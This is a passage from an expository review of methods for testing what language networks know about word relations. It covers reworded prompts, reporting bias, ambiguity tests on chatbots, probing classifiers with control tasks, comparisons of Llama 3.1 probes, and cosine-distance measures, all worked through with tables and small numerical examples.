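| at least one wording | 65.7% |
| the wording from LAMA | 48.1% |
| every wording | 29.5% |

All three figures describe the same network, so any claim about the share of facts it "knows" is incomplete without the rule used to count them. Consistent answers alone aren't enough to show knowledge, because a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent but would have been right only 23% of the time.

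More training data seems to help. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on between a million and about 30 billion tokens. The versions trained on more data were more accurate and answered reworded problems more consistently.

### What people leave unsaid

Reporting bias is the difference between how often something is true and how often people mention it. In an extreme case noted by Lenat, nobody writes "You have to be awake to eat." Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, relate such omissions to a division of labour in conversation, in which speakers save effort by leaving out what they trust listeners to fill in.

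A made-up example shows how this can distort a network's answers. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 sheep are white and 10 are black. Writers mention a white sheep's colour 1% of the time, since readers would assume it, but a black sheep's colour 50% of the time. The text will then contain about ten mentions of white sheep and five of black ones. A network that predicts this text well will complete "The colour of the sheep was ___" with "black" about a third of the time, though only 1% of the sheep are black. The frequency of a statement in text is proportional to how often it is true multiplied by how often people mention it when it is, and training pushes the network to match that product.

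A low probability for a true statement may therefore mean only that people seldom write it. As another symptom, Elazar and colleagues mention that networks overestimate events and actions. More text of the same kind would not remove the bias, because it would have the same omissions. But the network may still have learned an omitted fact from indirect evidence, and a different question might bring it out.

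### Sorting errors by relation

Later networks could answer whole questions, so researchers no longer had to rely on fill-in-the-blank prompts. But an ordinary question seldom names the relation it depends on. In *CommonsenseVIS*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a program that uses ConceptNet to find that relation. They tried the program on UnifiedQA, a question-answering network that got 71% of 1,221 multiple-choice questions right. The question writers had started from ConceptNet triples, so a relation such as AtLocation or Causes already linked each question's main concept to the right answer.

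The program groups the questions by relation and shows the accuracy for each group. It also looks up links in ConceptNet between the words of the question and the answer, and estimates how much each word influenced the network's choice. A user can then reword a question and run it again. One expert who examined the Causes relation found a cluster of failures about emotions. Even when he simplified a question to ask directly what follows from releasing built-up energy, UnifiedQA chose "exhaustion" over the expected answer, "wonderful".

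Another expert looked at AtLocation, where UnifiedQA did well overall. In one question, a man wanted air conditioning while he watched the game on Saturday, and the network answered "movie theatre" rather than "house". The expert changed what the man was watching to television or a live show, but the answer stayed the same. The network had probably learned that movie theatres have air conditioning but failed to use the rest of the sentence. In an accuracy score for AtLocation, this error would count as a gap in its knowledge of locations.

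An outside expert checked 100 questions for Wang and colleagues and found that the links from ConceptNet covered the necessary knowledge in 91. But some participants in their user study noted that these links are not always the ones a question depends on, and some of ConceptNet's entries are wrong. A word's importance is also weak evidence about relations, because a network can give weight to both "air conditioning" and "game" without connecting them as a person would.

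The format of multiple-choice questions may also steer a network towards wrong options. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) unintentionally illustrate this problem in *Explaining Black-box Language Models with Knowledge Probing Systems*. They asked several networks to choose the role that a person or thing plays in a situation, such as the traveller in a journey. Random guessing scored about 34%, BERT 33%, and three related networks between 21% and 25%. A network that knew nothing would score near chance, so the three lower scores suggest that the format steered those networks towards wrong options. Those scores are therefore weak evidence of what the networks had learned.

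### "Why can it fly?"

Ellinger and Groh tested whether chatbots use commonsense relations when a question does not ask about them directly. They took eight relations from ConceptNet: four abilities under CapableOf (fly, swim, run fast and climb trees), three properties under HasProperty (sweet, hot and loud), and MadeOf wood. In each test, a short conversation introduced a few things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asked a question like "Why can it fly?"

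In 52 of the conversations, only one of two things fitted the question. In the other 227, two of three things fitted, so the question remained ambiguous even to someone who knew that drums can't fly. The researchers ran every conversation in five languages, once unchanged and once with the added instruction "Respond in simple language." The networks were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek v3, Qwen3-32B and the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. None of these is among today's strongest, so the scores are not a measure of current chatbots.

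Ellinger and Groh counted a reply to an ambiguous question as correct if it asked what the user meant, hedged while naming at least one of the things, or covered both things that fitted. They called a reply direct if it named everything that fitted and nothing else. Another network, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the replies and agreed with a human on the type of reply in 98% of 500 English cases.

When only one thing fitted, every network was correct at least 90% of the time in every language, with or without the instruction. The replies were less often direct, because many also mentioned the thing that did not fit. On the ambiguous questions, the English results were much more varied:

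| Network | Correct, normal | Correct, simple | Direct, normal | Direct, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 18% | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 33% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61% | 48% | 4% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15% | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 5% | 7% | 4% |

Asking for simple language probably did not remove GPT-4o's knowledge of which things can fly, since the same instruction did little harm when only one thing fitted. But it did change the style of the replies. Averaged over all networks and languages, 97% of the replies in simple language committed to an answer, compared with 78% of the normal ones. The singular "it" also encourages an answer about one thing, which the scoring counts as wrong. The drop therefore mainly reflects how readily the networks give hedged answers or reply with questions.

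Ellinger and Groh's follow-up tests support this reading. When they told GPT-4o to resolve the ambiguity with common sense first, and to ask for clarification if that failed, its English score fell from 81% to 44%. In about half the cases, it chose one of the two things that fitted and ignored the other, although it recognised each when asked about it separately. The order in which things were mentioned also affected the choice. With the simple prompt, the networks picked the third thing mentioned 43% of the time and the second 23%, averaged over all possible orders.

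They also trained Llama further on 1,388 pairs of better and worse replies, nearly all about flying. With the normal prompt, its share of correct replies to ambiguous questions about the other seven relations rose from 13% to 96%. The gain came from learning to reply with questions and hedges, since the training could hardly have taught Llama what is sweet or made of wood. Llama now often replied this way even when only one thing fitted.

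### From answers to knowledge

A correct answer shows that a network can produce a relation under the conditions of the test. The evidence is stronger if the answer stays the same when the question is reworded but changes when the subject or the relation changes. A network that gives a default answer such as "wood" would fail the second requirement. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the relation is missing, because the wording, the candidate answers or the network's bias towards certain replies may be responsible. Researchers can also use logical rules to resolve contradictions between answers, but part of the resulting consistency then comes from the rules.

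We cannot tell from a network's answers whether it stores the relation or computes it, because both kinds of network could give the same answer to every question. Asking the network how it produced an answer only yields another answer, which may not describe the actual computation.

Success on one task also doesn't mean that the network uses the relation in others. Asking GPT-4o about only one thing at a time would not have shown how often it overlooked the second when asked about two.

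## Training classifiers on a network's representations

A network's answers depend on the wording of the question and on the kinds of reply the network favours. A probe avoids both problems by using the network's internal representations instead. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from these representations, in this case the relation between two words, while the network stays fixed. But some of the probe's success may come from its own training rather than from the network.

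### How a probe is trained

To build a probe for IsA, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect word pairs that stand in the relation, such as robin and bird, and pairs that do not, such as robin and fish.
2. Run the words through the network, usually inside sentences, and record their vectors at one layer.
3. Show the probe most of the pairs with their correct labels, and adjust its weights until it predicts the labels well.
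4. Test the probe on the remaining pairs.

The simplest probe is linear. For each possible label r, it computes a score from the representation x:

z_r = w_r · x + b_r

where the vector w_r and the number b_r are what the probe learns. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_r = exp(z_r) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The sum runs over all the labels, and the probe predicts the label with the highest probability. Larger probes have one or more hidden layers of neurons between the representation and the scores, so they can detect combinations of numbers that a weighted sum cannot.

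Unlike cosines, a linear probe also gets round the problem of coordinates, because its weights can adjust to cancel any stretch of the axes.

### Random labels as a control

A large enough probe can learn almost any labelling of its training words, whether or not the network has organised the words that way. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, a language network from 2018. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech labels applied to each word in a collection of English sentences.

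For comparison, they invented a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. If "robin" happened to draw the label for a past-tense verb, then every "robin" counted as a past-tense verb. No fact about English predicts these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones:

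| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes scored almost the same on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden neurons did nearly as well on random labels, so much of its 97.3% accuracy could come from memorising, though this low selectivity doesn't prove it. Making the probe smaller improved selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not improve selectivity reliably.

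Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the words, which makes each word easier to recognise and its label easier to memorise. The same could happen with IsA, so the layer with the highest accuracy may not be the one that best represents the relation.

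Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is the best way to solve such a task, and the task bears little resemblance to natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but a different test had shown the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A probe must recognise a word to memorise its label, and it gets the information it needs to do so from the network.

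Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. But a control rules out only the shortcut it imitates. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so position is the only clue left. All 50 probes beat this control. For Llama 3.1, the average margin was 0.28, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

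Probes can also be compared with a classifier that doesn't use the network. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 identified the capabilities that a user's request calls for with 94.0% accuracy. A classifier that only counted the words in the request reached 83.3%, so most of that success did not require a network. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were 60.5% accurate and the word-counting classifier 38.6%. This wider gap is better evidence that Llama's representations contain information beyond the wording.

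### Memorising typical hypernyms

Relation probes have their own shortcut, called lexical memorisation. Suppose 50 of the training pairs end in "animal" and 45 of them are true. A probe that accepts every pair ending in "animal" gets 90% of these right without using the first word, but it also accepts IsA(spoon, animal). Levy and colleagues warned in 2015 that classifiers for hypernymy tend to recognise typical hypernyms instead of comparing the two words.

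In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) tested whether a probe could recognize hypernym pairs from BERT's word vectors. They paired nine hypernyms (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable) with several hundred hyponyms that have only one sense in WordNet. Half the pairs were false, and to make these hard to reject, the researchers matched each hyponym with a wrong hypernym from the same broad group, such as robin with fish. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer on the two words' vectors, taken from Wikipedia sentences. A control probe trained on the hypernym's vector alone scored 48%, no better than chance, so the hypernym alone did not reveal whether a pair was true.

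In one version of the experiment, the probe had met the test hypernyms in training but not the hyponyms. In the other, it had met neither word:

| Vectors | Hypernym familiar | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| Fixed word vectors (best of three types) | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% |

BERT's vectors were far more useful than fixed word vectors (which are the same in every sentence) when the hypernyms were familiar, but had no advantage when both words were new.

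The 92.8% score cannot come from favouring typical hypernyms, because the hypernym alone did not help. The probe more likely learned nine separate tests, one for whether a word is a bird, another for whether it is a tool, and so on. Such a test works on a new bird only if BERT's vectors group birds together, so the score is evidence about BERT. But a test for birds is useless when the hypernym is "vehicle", and the result does not require a general IsA relation that covers both.

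The 58.5% result also has a weakness, because the probe may have failed for lack of examples. The data contained only nine hypernyms, and the probe had to learn the general relation from even fewer. About 79% of the errors in the experiment were false pairs that the probe accepted.

Ravichander and colleagues also had BERT fill in blanks, and its accuracy similarly depended on the particular case. BERT had to choose among the nine hypernyms. It correctly completed 67.5% of 576 singular sentences such as "A robin is a ___", but 44.1% of the plural ones, and it got both versions right for 36.6% of the words. For example, it completed "cars are" with "trees". Its accuracy was 78.3% on pairs that appear on Wikipedia in the exact form "x is a y", which suggests that BERT had learned some IsA statements directly from text.

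### Both words in one sentence

Two studies from 2026 probed the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and got very different results. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) used 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy and hyponymy. It added 1,000 random pairs, such as dog and table, as a fifth class, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers put each pair into three neutral sentences, including "Consider A and B together", and averaged the network's vectors over each sentence. A linear probe then predicted the class from this average alone. No test word appeared in the training pairs.

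For comparison, they ran the same test on GPT-2, a 2019 network with 124 million weights:

| Class | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1, mean of all layers | Llama 3.1, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Random pair | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Hyponymy | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

All the scores are far above 0.20. The best-layer figures are slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen by its test accuracy. Evidence of the relations was spread broadly around the middle of each network, and no layer specialised in them.

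The probe's success depended partly on the sentences used. When Diera and Scherp tested it on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", its accuracy, averaged over Llama's layers and the relations, fell from 0.72 to 0.47. With the bare word pair, it fell to 0.55. Accuracy at the best layer was much higher, at 0.92 for the new sentence and 0.74 for the bare pair. They conclude that the representations still contain the relation but that the probe no longer fits them well. The best layer's accuracy is consistent with this, but a researcher who had chosen a layer in advance might have got a much worse result.

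They also swapped the words in each pair, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair. A probe that had learned the direction of the relation should do equally well on both. In a test limited to hypernym, hyponym and random pairs, Llama's accuracy after the swap fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on hypernym pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 on hyponym pairs. Its accuracy on random pairs stayed at 0.91.

Diera and Scherp take the uneven drop to mean that Llama represents hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. But the two sets contain different words, and any difference that doesn't depend on order, such as how general or common the words are, would help the probe in the original order and mislead it after the swap. The drop therefore shows that the probe did not rely on direction alone, but the cause could lie in the word lists as well as in Llama.

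### Could the words give the antonyms away?

A score of 0.98 for antonymy is surprisingly high, and part of speech is one possible explanation. WordNet arranges adjectives around pairs of antonyms and gives them no hypernyms, so a probe could tell some antonym pairs from hypernym pairs just by recognising adjectives.

Diera and Scherp report that the whole collection is 66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives, but they give no breakdown by relation. Eleven per cent of 5,000 pairs is 550, so even if every adjective pair were an antonym pair, adjectives would make up only 55% of the antonyms. A classifier therefore could not reach 0.98 by recognising adjectives alone.

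If the other 450 antonym pairs were all verbs, a probe that answered "antonymy" for every adjective and verb would find all the antonyms, but it would also mislabel the 700 verb pairs in the other four classes. The probe's error rates on those classes, each at its best layer, add up to about 740 errors in 4,000 pairs. This extreme case is therefore possible only if nearly every error was a verb pair that the probe called antonyms, which is unlikely. Part of speech may account for some of the score, and only a breakdown by relation could show how much.

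Other clues in single words could matter more. Suppose that the probe's input were just the average of two fixed word vectors. A linear probe scores such an average by adding up a separate score for each word:

score(a, b) = ½s(a) + ½s(b)

where s(a) is the score of the word a by itself. Now compare two antonym pairs, hot–cold and big–small, with two mismatched pairs, hot–small and big–cold. Both sets contain the same four words, so their total scores are equal. The probe cannot rank both antonym pairs above both mismatched ones, whatever weights it learns.

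Llama's vector for a word depends on the words before it, so the vector for "small" changes when "hot" comes earlier in the sentence. A probe that could tell antonym pairs from reshuffled ones would therefore show that Llama had combined the two words. But Diera and Scherp drew their random pairs from WordNet in general instead of reshuffling the antonyms. The probe could gain accuracy by learning what kind of word tends to have an antonym, or by detecting prefixes, as in "unhappy". Keeping the test words out of training does not remove either clue, since both carry over to new words. Running the same probe on fixed word vectors would show how much these clues add to its accuracy.

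### Injecting and removing sparse features

Diera and Scherp next asked whether a few features were responsible for the probe's predictions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a sum of learned features. For Llama, the autoencoder had 32,768 features. They trained a linear probe on the strengths of these features and selected the 256 with the largest weights for each relation. They then injected these features into representations of random pairs, to see whether the probe would predict the relation, and set them to zero in pairs that did have the relation.

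| Relation | Rise in the share assigned to the relation after injection | Share of pairs lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 |

These look like effects on the network, but Diera and Scherp measured them only on the probe, and they make no claim about the words that Llama would produce. The probe's score for a relation is a weighted sum of feature strengths:

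score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Setting feature j to zero removes wⱼzⱼ from the sum. The researchers chose the features with the largest weights, so large effects on the score mostly result from that choice. Changing the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect, as expected when random features have smaller weights.

The same procedure had smaller effects on GPT-2, where injection changed at most 9% of predictions and removal at most 14%. In Llama, changing less than 1% of the features was enough to change most of the probe's answers, so the evidence is more concentrated there. These results don't show whether Llama uses those features when it writes about robins and birds. To find out, a researcher would have to put the changed representation back into the network and look at its output.

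Diera and Scherp also infer that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, because injecting the features worked well but removing them lost only 35% of the pairs, compared with 41% for hyponymy. However, the probe could lose only pairs it had classified correctly. If its accuracy was close to the best-layer figures above, it lost just under half of those pairs for both relations (0.35 out of 0.75 for hypernymy and 0.41 out of 0.84 for hyponymy). The probe's margin, the gap between the correct relation and its closest rival, is better evidence of redundancy. Removing the features shrank the margin by 0.18 for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy on a standardised scale.

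### A score that can run one way

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, gave their probe a separate vector for each word in a pair. They took the words from SemCor, a set of 352 articles published before the 1970s in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word. They used only nouns, which removes part of speech as a clue, and dropped every pair whose words occurred in the same sentence. They also kept all the test words out of training because of Ravichander and colleagues' result on BERT, which Cao, Yamada and colleagues report with the familiar and unfamiliar words swapped.

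Their probe is bilinear. It scores a relation by multiplying the first word's vector e_w, a square matrix W that it has learned for that relation, and the second word's vector e_v:

score = e_wᵀ W e_v

With two numbers per word, a suitable matrix for IsA would be

W = [0 1; −1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The score is then w₁v₂ − w₂v₁. If robin has the vector (2, 1) and bird has (1, 2), the two orders give opposite results:

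- robin, then bird: 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3
- bird, then robin: 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3

The probe accepts IsA(robin, bird) and rejects IsA(bird, robin). Cosine similarity can't distinguish the two because it is the same in both orders. For a symmetric relation such as Antonym, the probe can learn a symmetric matrix, for example W = [−1 0; 0 1]. With hot at (1, 2) and cold at (−1, 2), the score is 5 in both orders.

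However, the formula doesn't guarantee that a relation is transitive. If we add animal at (−1, 2) and organism at (−2, −2) to the IsA example, each step up the chain gets a positive score: 3 for robin to bird, 4 for bird to animal and 6 for animal to organism. Robin to animal gets 5, but robin to organism gets −2. So a bilinear probe can learn every direct link and still get some indirect ones wrong.

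The probe can also fit its training data closely because it has so many weights. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so each relation's matrix has about 16.8 million weights. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a second probe in the same way, but replaced every vector with random numbers. This probe can learn only how common each relation is. They subtracted its score from the real probe's and called the difference controlled performance. A control task instead keeps the real representations and randomizes the labels.

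They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "hypernymy" answers that are right) and recall (the share of hypernym pairs that it finds). The results for Llama were as follows, with the random probe's scores worked out by subtraction:

| Relation of the first word to the second | Share of pairs | F1 | Random vectors | Controlled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
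| IsA (hypernymy) | 28.5% | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| IsA reversed (hyponymy) | 27.9% | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| PartOf | 6.9% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| HasA | 7.6% | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 7.2% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 3.5% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 18.5% | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The probe was much better at recognising that two words are unrelated than at naming a relation, and it did better on the asymmetric relations than on synonyms and antonyms. Fixed word vectors from fastText, an older method, scored 0.16 on antonyms, slightly better than Llama. Cao and colleagues suggest that antonymy depends on the particular words as well as their meanings, a point the founders of WordNet had made about "rise" and "descend".

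Llama averaged 0.24 over all seven classes, ahead of two other recent networks, ModernBERT (0.20) and LLaDA (0.15). The three differ in size and training data, so the ranking is weak evidence of which kind of training is best.

### Direction and chains

To test whether the probe could identify the direction of a relation, Cao and colleagues ran every test pair through it in both orders. A hypernym pair counted as correct only if the probe answered "hypernymy" in one order and "hyponymy" in the other. For antonyms and synonyms, the answer had to be correct in both orders. They also kept the same pair from appearing in both orders in the data, so the probe could not learn the reversal from examples.

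The highest score after subtracting the control was 0.18, Llama's result for hypernymy. Hyponymy reached 0.17, PartOf and HasA 0.07, antonymy 0.05 and synonymy 0.02. These scores are low partly because a pair that the probe failed to recognise in the first place also counts as a failure. Before subtraction, the score for hypernymy was 0.25. If the probe's recall was near its F1 of 0.49, it gave the correct reverse answer for about half the hypernym pairs that it recognised.

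For transitivity, they trained the probe only on direct links, such as gym and building, and tested it on indirect ones, such as gym and object. Lin and Ng had reported better results in 2022. When their probe on BERT recognised both links of a two-step chain, it also recognised the combined link about 80% of the time. But they had trained it on indirect pairs as well as direct ones, so it could have learned the indirect links from examples.

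With direct links only, Llama's controlled score for hypernymy stayed above 0.10 at distances of two to six steps. It then declined further, and at nine steps the probe did worse than the one trained on random vectors. The average was 0.15 for hypernymy and 0.12 for hyponymy. Cao and colleagues propose that sentences about gyms and buildings share clues, such as words for being inside something, while sentences about objects in general have little in common with either.

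The test measures whether one fixed formula, fitted to direct links, also covers indirect ones. Llama could score poorly and still compute an indirect link, such as the one from robin to animal, when it needs one to answer a question.

### Word form against context

A word's representation combines information about the word with information from its sentence, and either could help a probe. Cao and colleagues removed each in turn and trained new probes on what was left. They removed the word by replacing it with a blank or, for Llama, by using the preceding token's representation instead. They removed the context by disrupting attention, the mechanism that adds information from other words to a word's representation. In one version each word attended only to itself, and in the other it attended equally to every word.

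Removing the word lowered Llama's scores more than removing the correct context did. For hypernymy, its controlled F1 fell by an average of 0.17 without the word and 0.06 without the correct context. ModernBERT and LLaDA showed the opposite pattern. ModernBERT lost 0.11 without the word and 0.15 without the context, and LLaDA lost 0.12 and 0.17. (One sentence in the results section states the opposite of these findings, but the tables, abstract and conclusion all agree on them.) For the indirect links, Llama's hypernymy score rose by 0.07 without the correct context and fell by 0.24 without the word.

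The difference may come from which words each network uses as context. Llama processes text from left to right, so its vector for "robin" contains nothing from the words after it. ModernBERT and LLaDA use the words on both sides. The IsA information that a probe finds in Llama's vectors therefore comes mostly from the word itself and should carry over from one sentence to another.

### Why the same network scores 0.98 and 0.15

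For antonymy, one probe on Llama scored 0.98 and the other 0.15. For hypernymy the figures are 0.75 and 0.25. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Diera and Scherp | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one average over a sentence with both words | two vectors from separate sentences |
| Words | nouns, verbs and adjectives | nouns |
| Classes | five of equal size | seven, from 3.5% to 28.5% of pairs |
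| Distinct antonym pairs | 1,000 | 125 |
| Layer | best of 32 | final |
| Score | accuracy | F1 minus that of a random probe |

Some of the gap comes from scoring. Suppose a detector finds 90% of antonyms and wrongly accepts 5% of all other pairs. With five equal classes of 1,000 pairs, it finds 900 antonyms and adds 200 false ones, for an F1 of 0.86. If only 3.5% of the pairs are antonyms, the same detector finds 3,150 in every 100,000 pairs but adds 4,825 false ones, and its F1 falls to 0.55. Subtracting the control lowers some scores further. It leaves the antonymy score unchanged but removes about half of the 0.49 for hypernymy, because that class is large enough for a probe without any information to score 0.24.

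The antonym probe of Cao and colleagues also had little to learn from, because its 95,066 examples are repeated occurrences of only 125 pairs of dictionary words. To keep training and test words apart, the researchers divided the vocabulary into four parts, tested on one part at a time and discarded pairs that straddled the division. If words fall into the parts independently, about 70 antonym pairs remain for training and eight for testing. Diera and Scherp had about ten times as many pairs to train on. A low score may therefore mean that the probe had too few pairs to find the pattern, even if Llama's vectors contain it.

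The choice of layer probably matters less, at least in Diera and Scherp's figures. Averaging over all of Llama's layers instead of using the best one lowers their result from 0.98 to 0.91 for antonymy and from 0.75 to 0.66 for hypernymy. The final layer could be worse than the average, because Llama predicts the next word directly from that layer's vectors, and "bird" seldom comes right after "robin".

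The most important difference is whether the network processes the two words together. When "hot" and "cold" share a sentence, Llama can compare them, and the averaged vector may contain the result. If they come from separate sentences, only the probe can compare them. Diera and Scherp's method can therefore detect relations that Llama computes from the shared sentence, while the method of Cao and colleagues can detect only what each word's vector already contains. Both results could be correct if Llama identifies antonyms that appear together but does not store the relation in a form that a bilinear probe can read. Testing this would require running the same noun pairs through Llama in shared sentences and in separate ones, with the same classes, layer and score.

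## Measuring distances between concepts

A researcher can calculate the distance between a network's vectors for two concepts without labelled examples or training. A probe needs labelled examples, and its score depends on how the researcher trained it. Distances are good for sorting concepts into groups such as animals and vehicles, but much worse for showing which relation connects two concepts.

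### Two measures of closeness

The cosine of two vectors depends only on the angle between them. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line from the end of one vector to the end of the other:

|u − v| = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can disagree because the cosine ignores length. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine of 1 but are 2.83 apart. If every vector has length 1, then |u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), and both measures rank all pairs in the same order. Both depend on the coordinates, since stretching an axis can reorder a concept's neighbours without changing any of the network's answers.

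### Categories and their typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared distances between concepts in more than 40 networks with results from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s. In those studies, people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories by how good an example each was of its category, such as chair for furniture. The networks had between 300 million and 72 billion weights. The comparison did not include closed networks such as GPT-5 and Claude, because outsiders cannot obtain their vectors.

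The researchers used k-means clustering to see whether the categories appear in the vectors. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers set k to the number of human categories but did not provide the category names. They then measured how well the groups matched the human ones with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups.

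The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter a network's first layer and about 0.55 at each network's best layer. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the same score was used to choose the best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, matching or beating networks a hundred times its size, and word2vec and GloVe, two older sets of fixed word vectors, came close to the large networks' best scores. So this kind of grouping does not require a large or recent network. The grouping also appears early in training. In OLMo-7B, whose developers saved copies at many stages, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* also reports that language networks arrange concepts much as Wikidata does.

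Networks did far worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether "robin" is also closer to "bird". They ranked items by their cosine with the category's name and compared this ranking with people's ratings, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no connection. With input-layer vectors, BERT reached 0.38, but most chatbot-type networks stayed below 0.15. The layers that grouped items best did even worse on typicality.

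Shani and colleagues conclude that networks capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their inner structure. Their test supports only the narrower claim that this cosine is a poor guide to typicality. The position of "bird" depends on everything people write about birds in general, and a network might still rate robins as more typical than penguins if asked.

They also report that the networks' groups are more compact than human categories, and suggest that networks favour compression over rich meaning. However, k-means forms groups by keeping the spread of the vectors within each group small. Human categories did not arise that way, so they are at a disadvantage on any score that rewards a small spread.

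### What a single distance leaves out

A distance, like a cosine, is the same in both directions, so no cut-off can accept IsA(robin, bird) and reject IsA(bird, robin). A bilinear probe can score the two orders differently.

Another solution is to measure depth as well as distance. Cao and colleagues report that Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) trained a linear probe on BERT to predict the number of steps between two words in WordNet's hierarchy and each word's depth in it. About twenty dimensions of BERT's space were enough to predict both. If robin and bird are one step apart and robin is deeper, then robin must be the hyponym. The order comes from the depths, though, and the result held only for words that occurred in the same sentence.

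Distances also mix up different relations. Suppose that robin and penguin each lie within 1 of bird. Robin and penguin can then be at most 2 apart, because the direct route between them is never longer than the route through bird (the triangle inequality). Any arrangement that puts hyponyms close to their hypernym therefore puts siblings fairly close to each other, and a sibling may be nearer than the hypernym. Wing and nest may also be close to bird, because people mention them together. A list of the nearest neighbours of "bird" could contain robin, wing, nest and animal without showing that each has a different relation to it.

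A distance cut-off doesn't preserve chains of IsA relations either. If robin is within 1 of bird and bird is within 1 of animal, robin may still be 2 away from animal. A cut-off of 1 would then include both links but exclude the relation that follows from them, that a robin is an animal.

### Why opposites lie close together

Antonyms are an awkward case because they have opposite meanings but appear in much the same sentences. Water, weather and soup, for example, can all be hot or cold. Cao and colleagues trace the theory behind word vectors to the linguist Zellig Harris, who argued in 1954 that the difference in meaning between two words roughly corresponds to the difference in the words around them. By that principle, hot and cold should be close in meaning.

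Here are some invented counts of how often four words occur near four others:

| | water | weather | soup | nest | Cosine with hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| warm | 30 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 0.96 |
| cold | 45 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| robin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0.07 |

If we treat each row as a vector, hot has a much lower cosine similarity to robin than to its own near-synonym or opposite, but its similarities to those two are almost the same. Real word vectors are more refined. For example, fastText's fixed word vectors come from a training method that in effect compresses a very large table of this kind, after correcting for how common each word is. But the correction does not remove the overlap in contexts.

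Training still rewards a network for distinguishing "hot" from "cold" when the difference affects the next word, as in "The soup was so cold that she". The two words' vectors may therefore encode the difference even if they are close together, which would explain how a probe can identify antonyms when cosine similarity cannot.

### Tversky's one-way similarity

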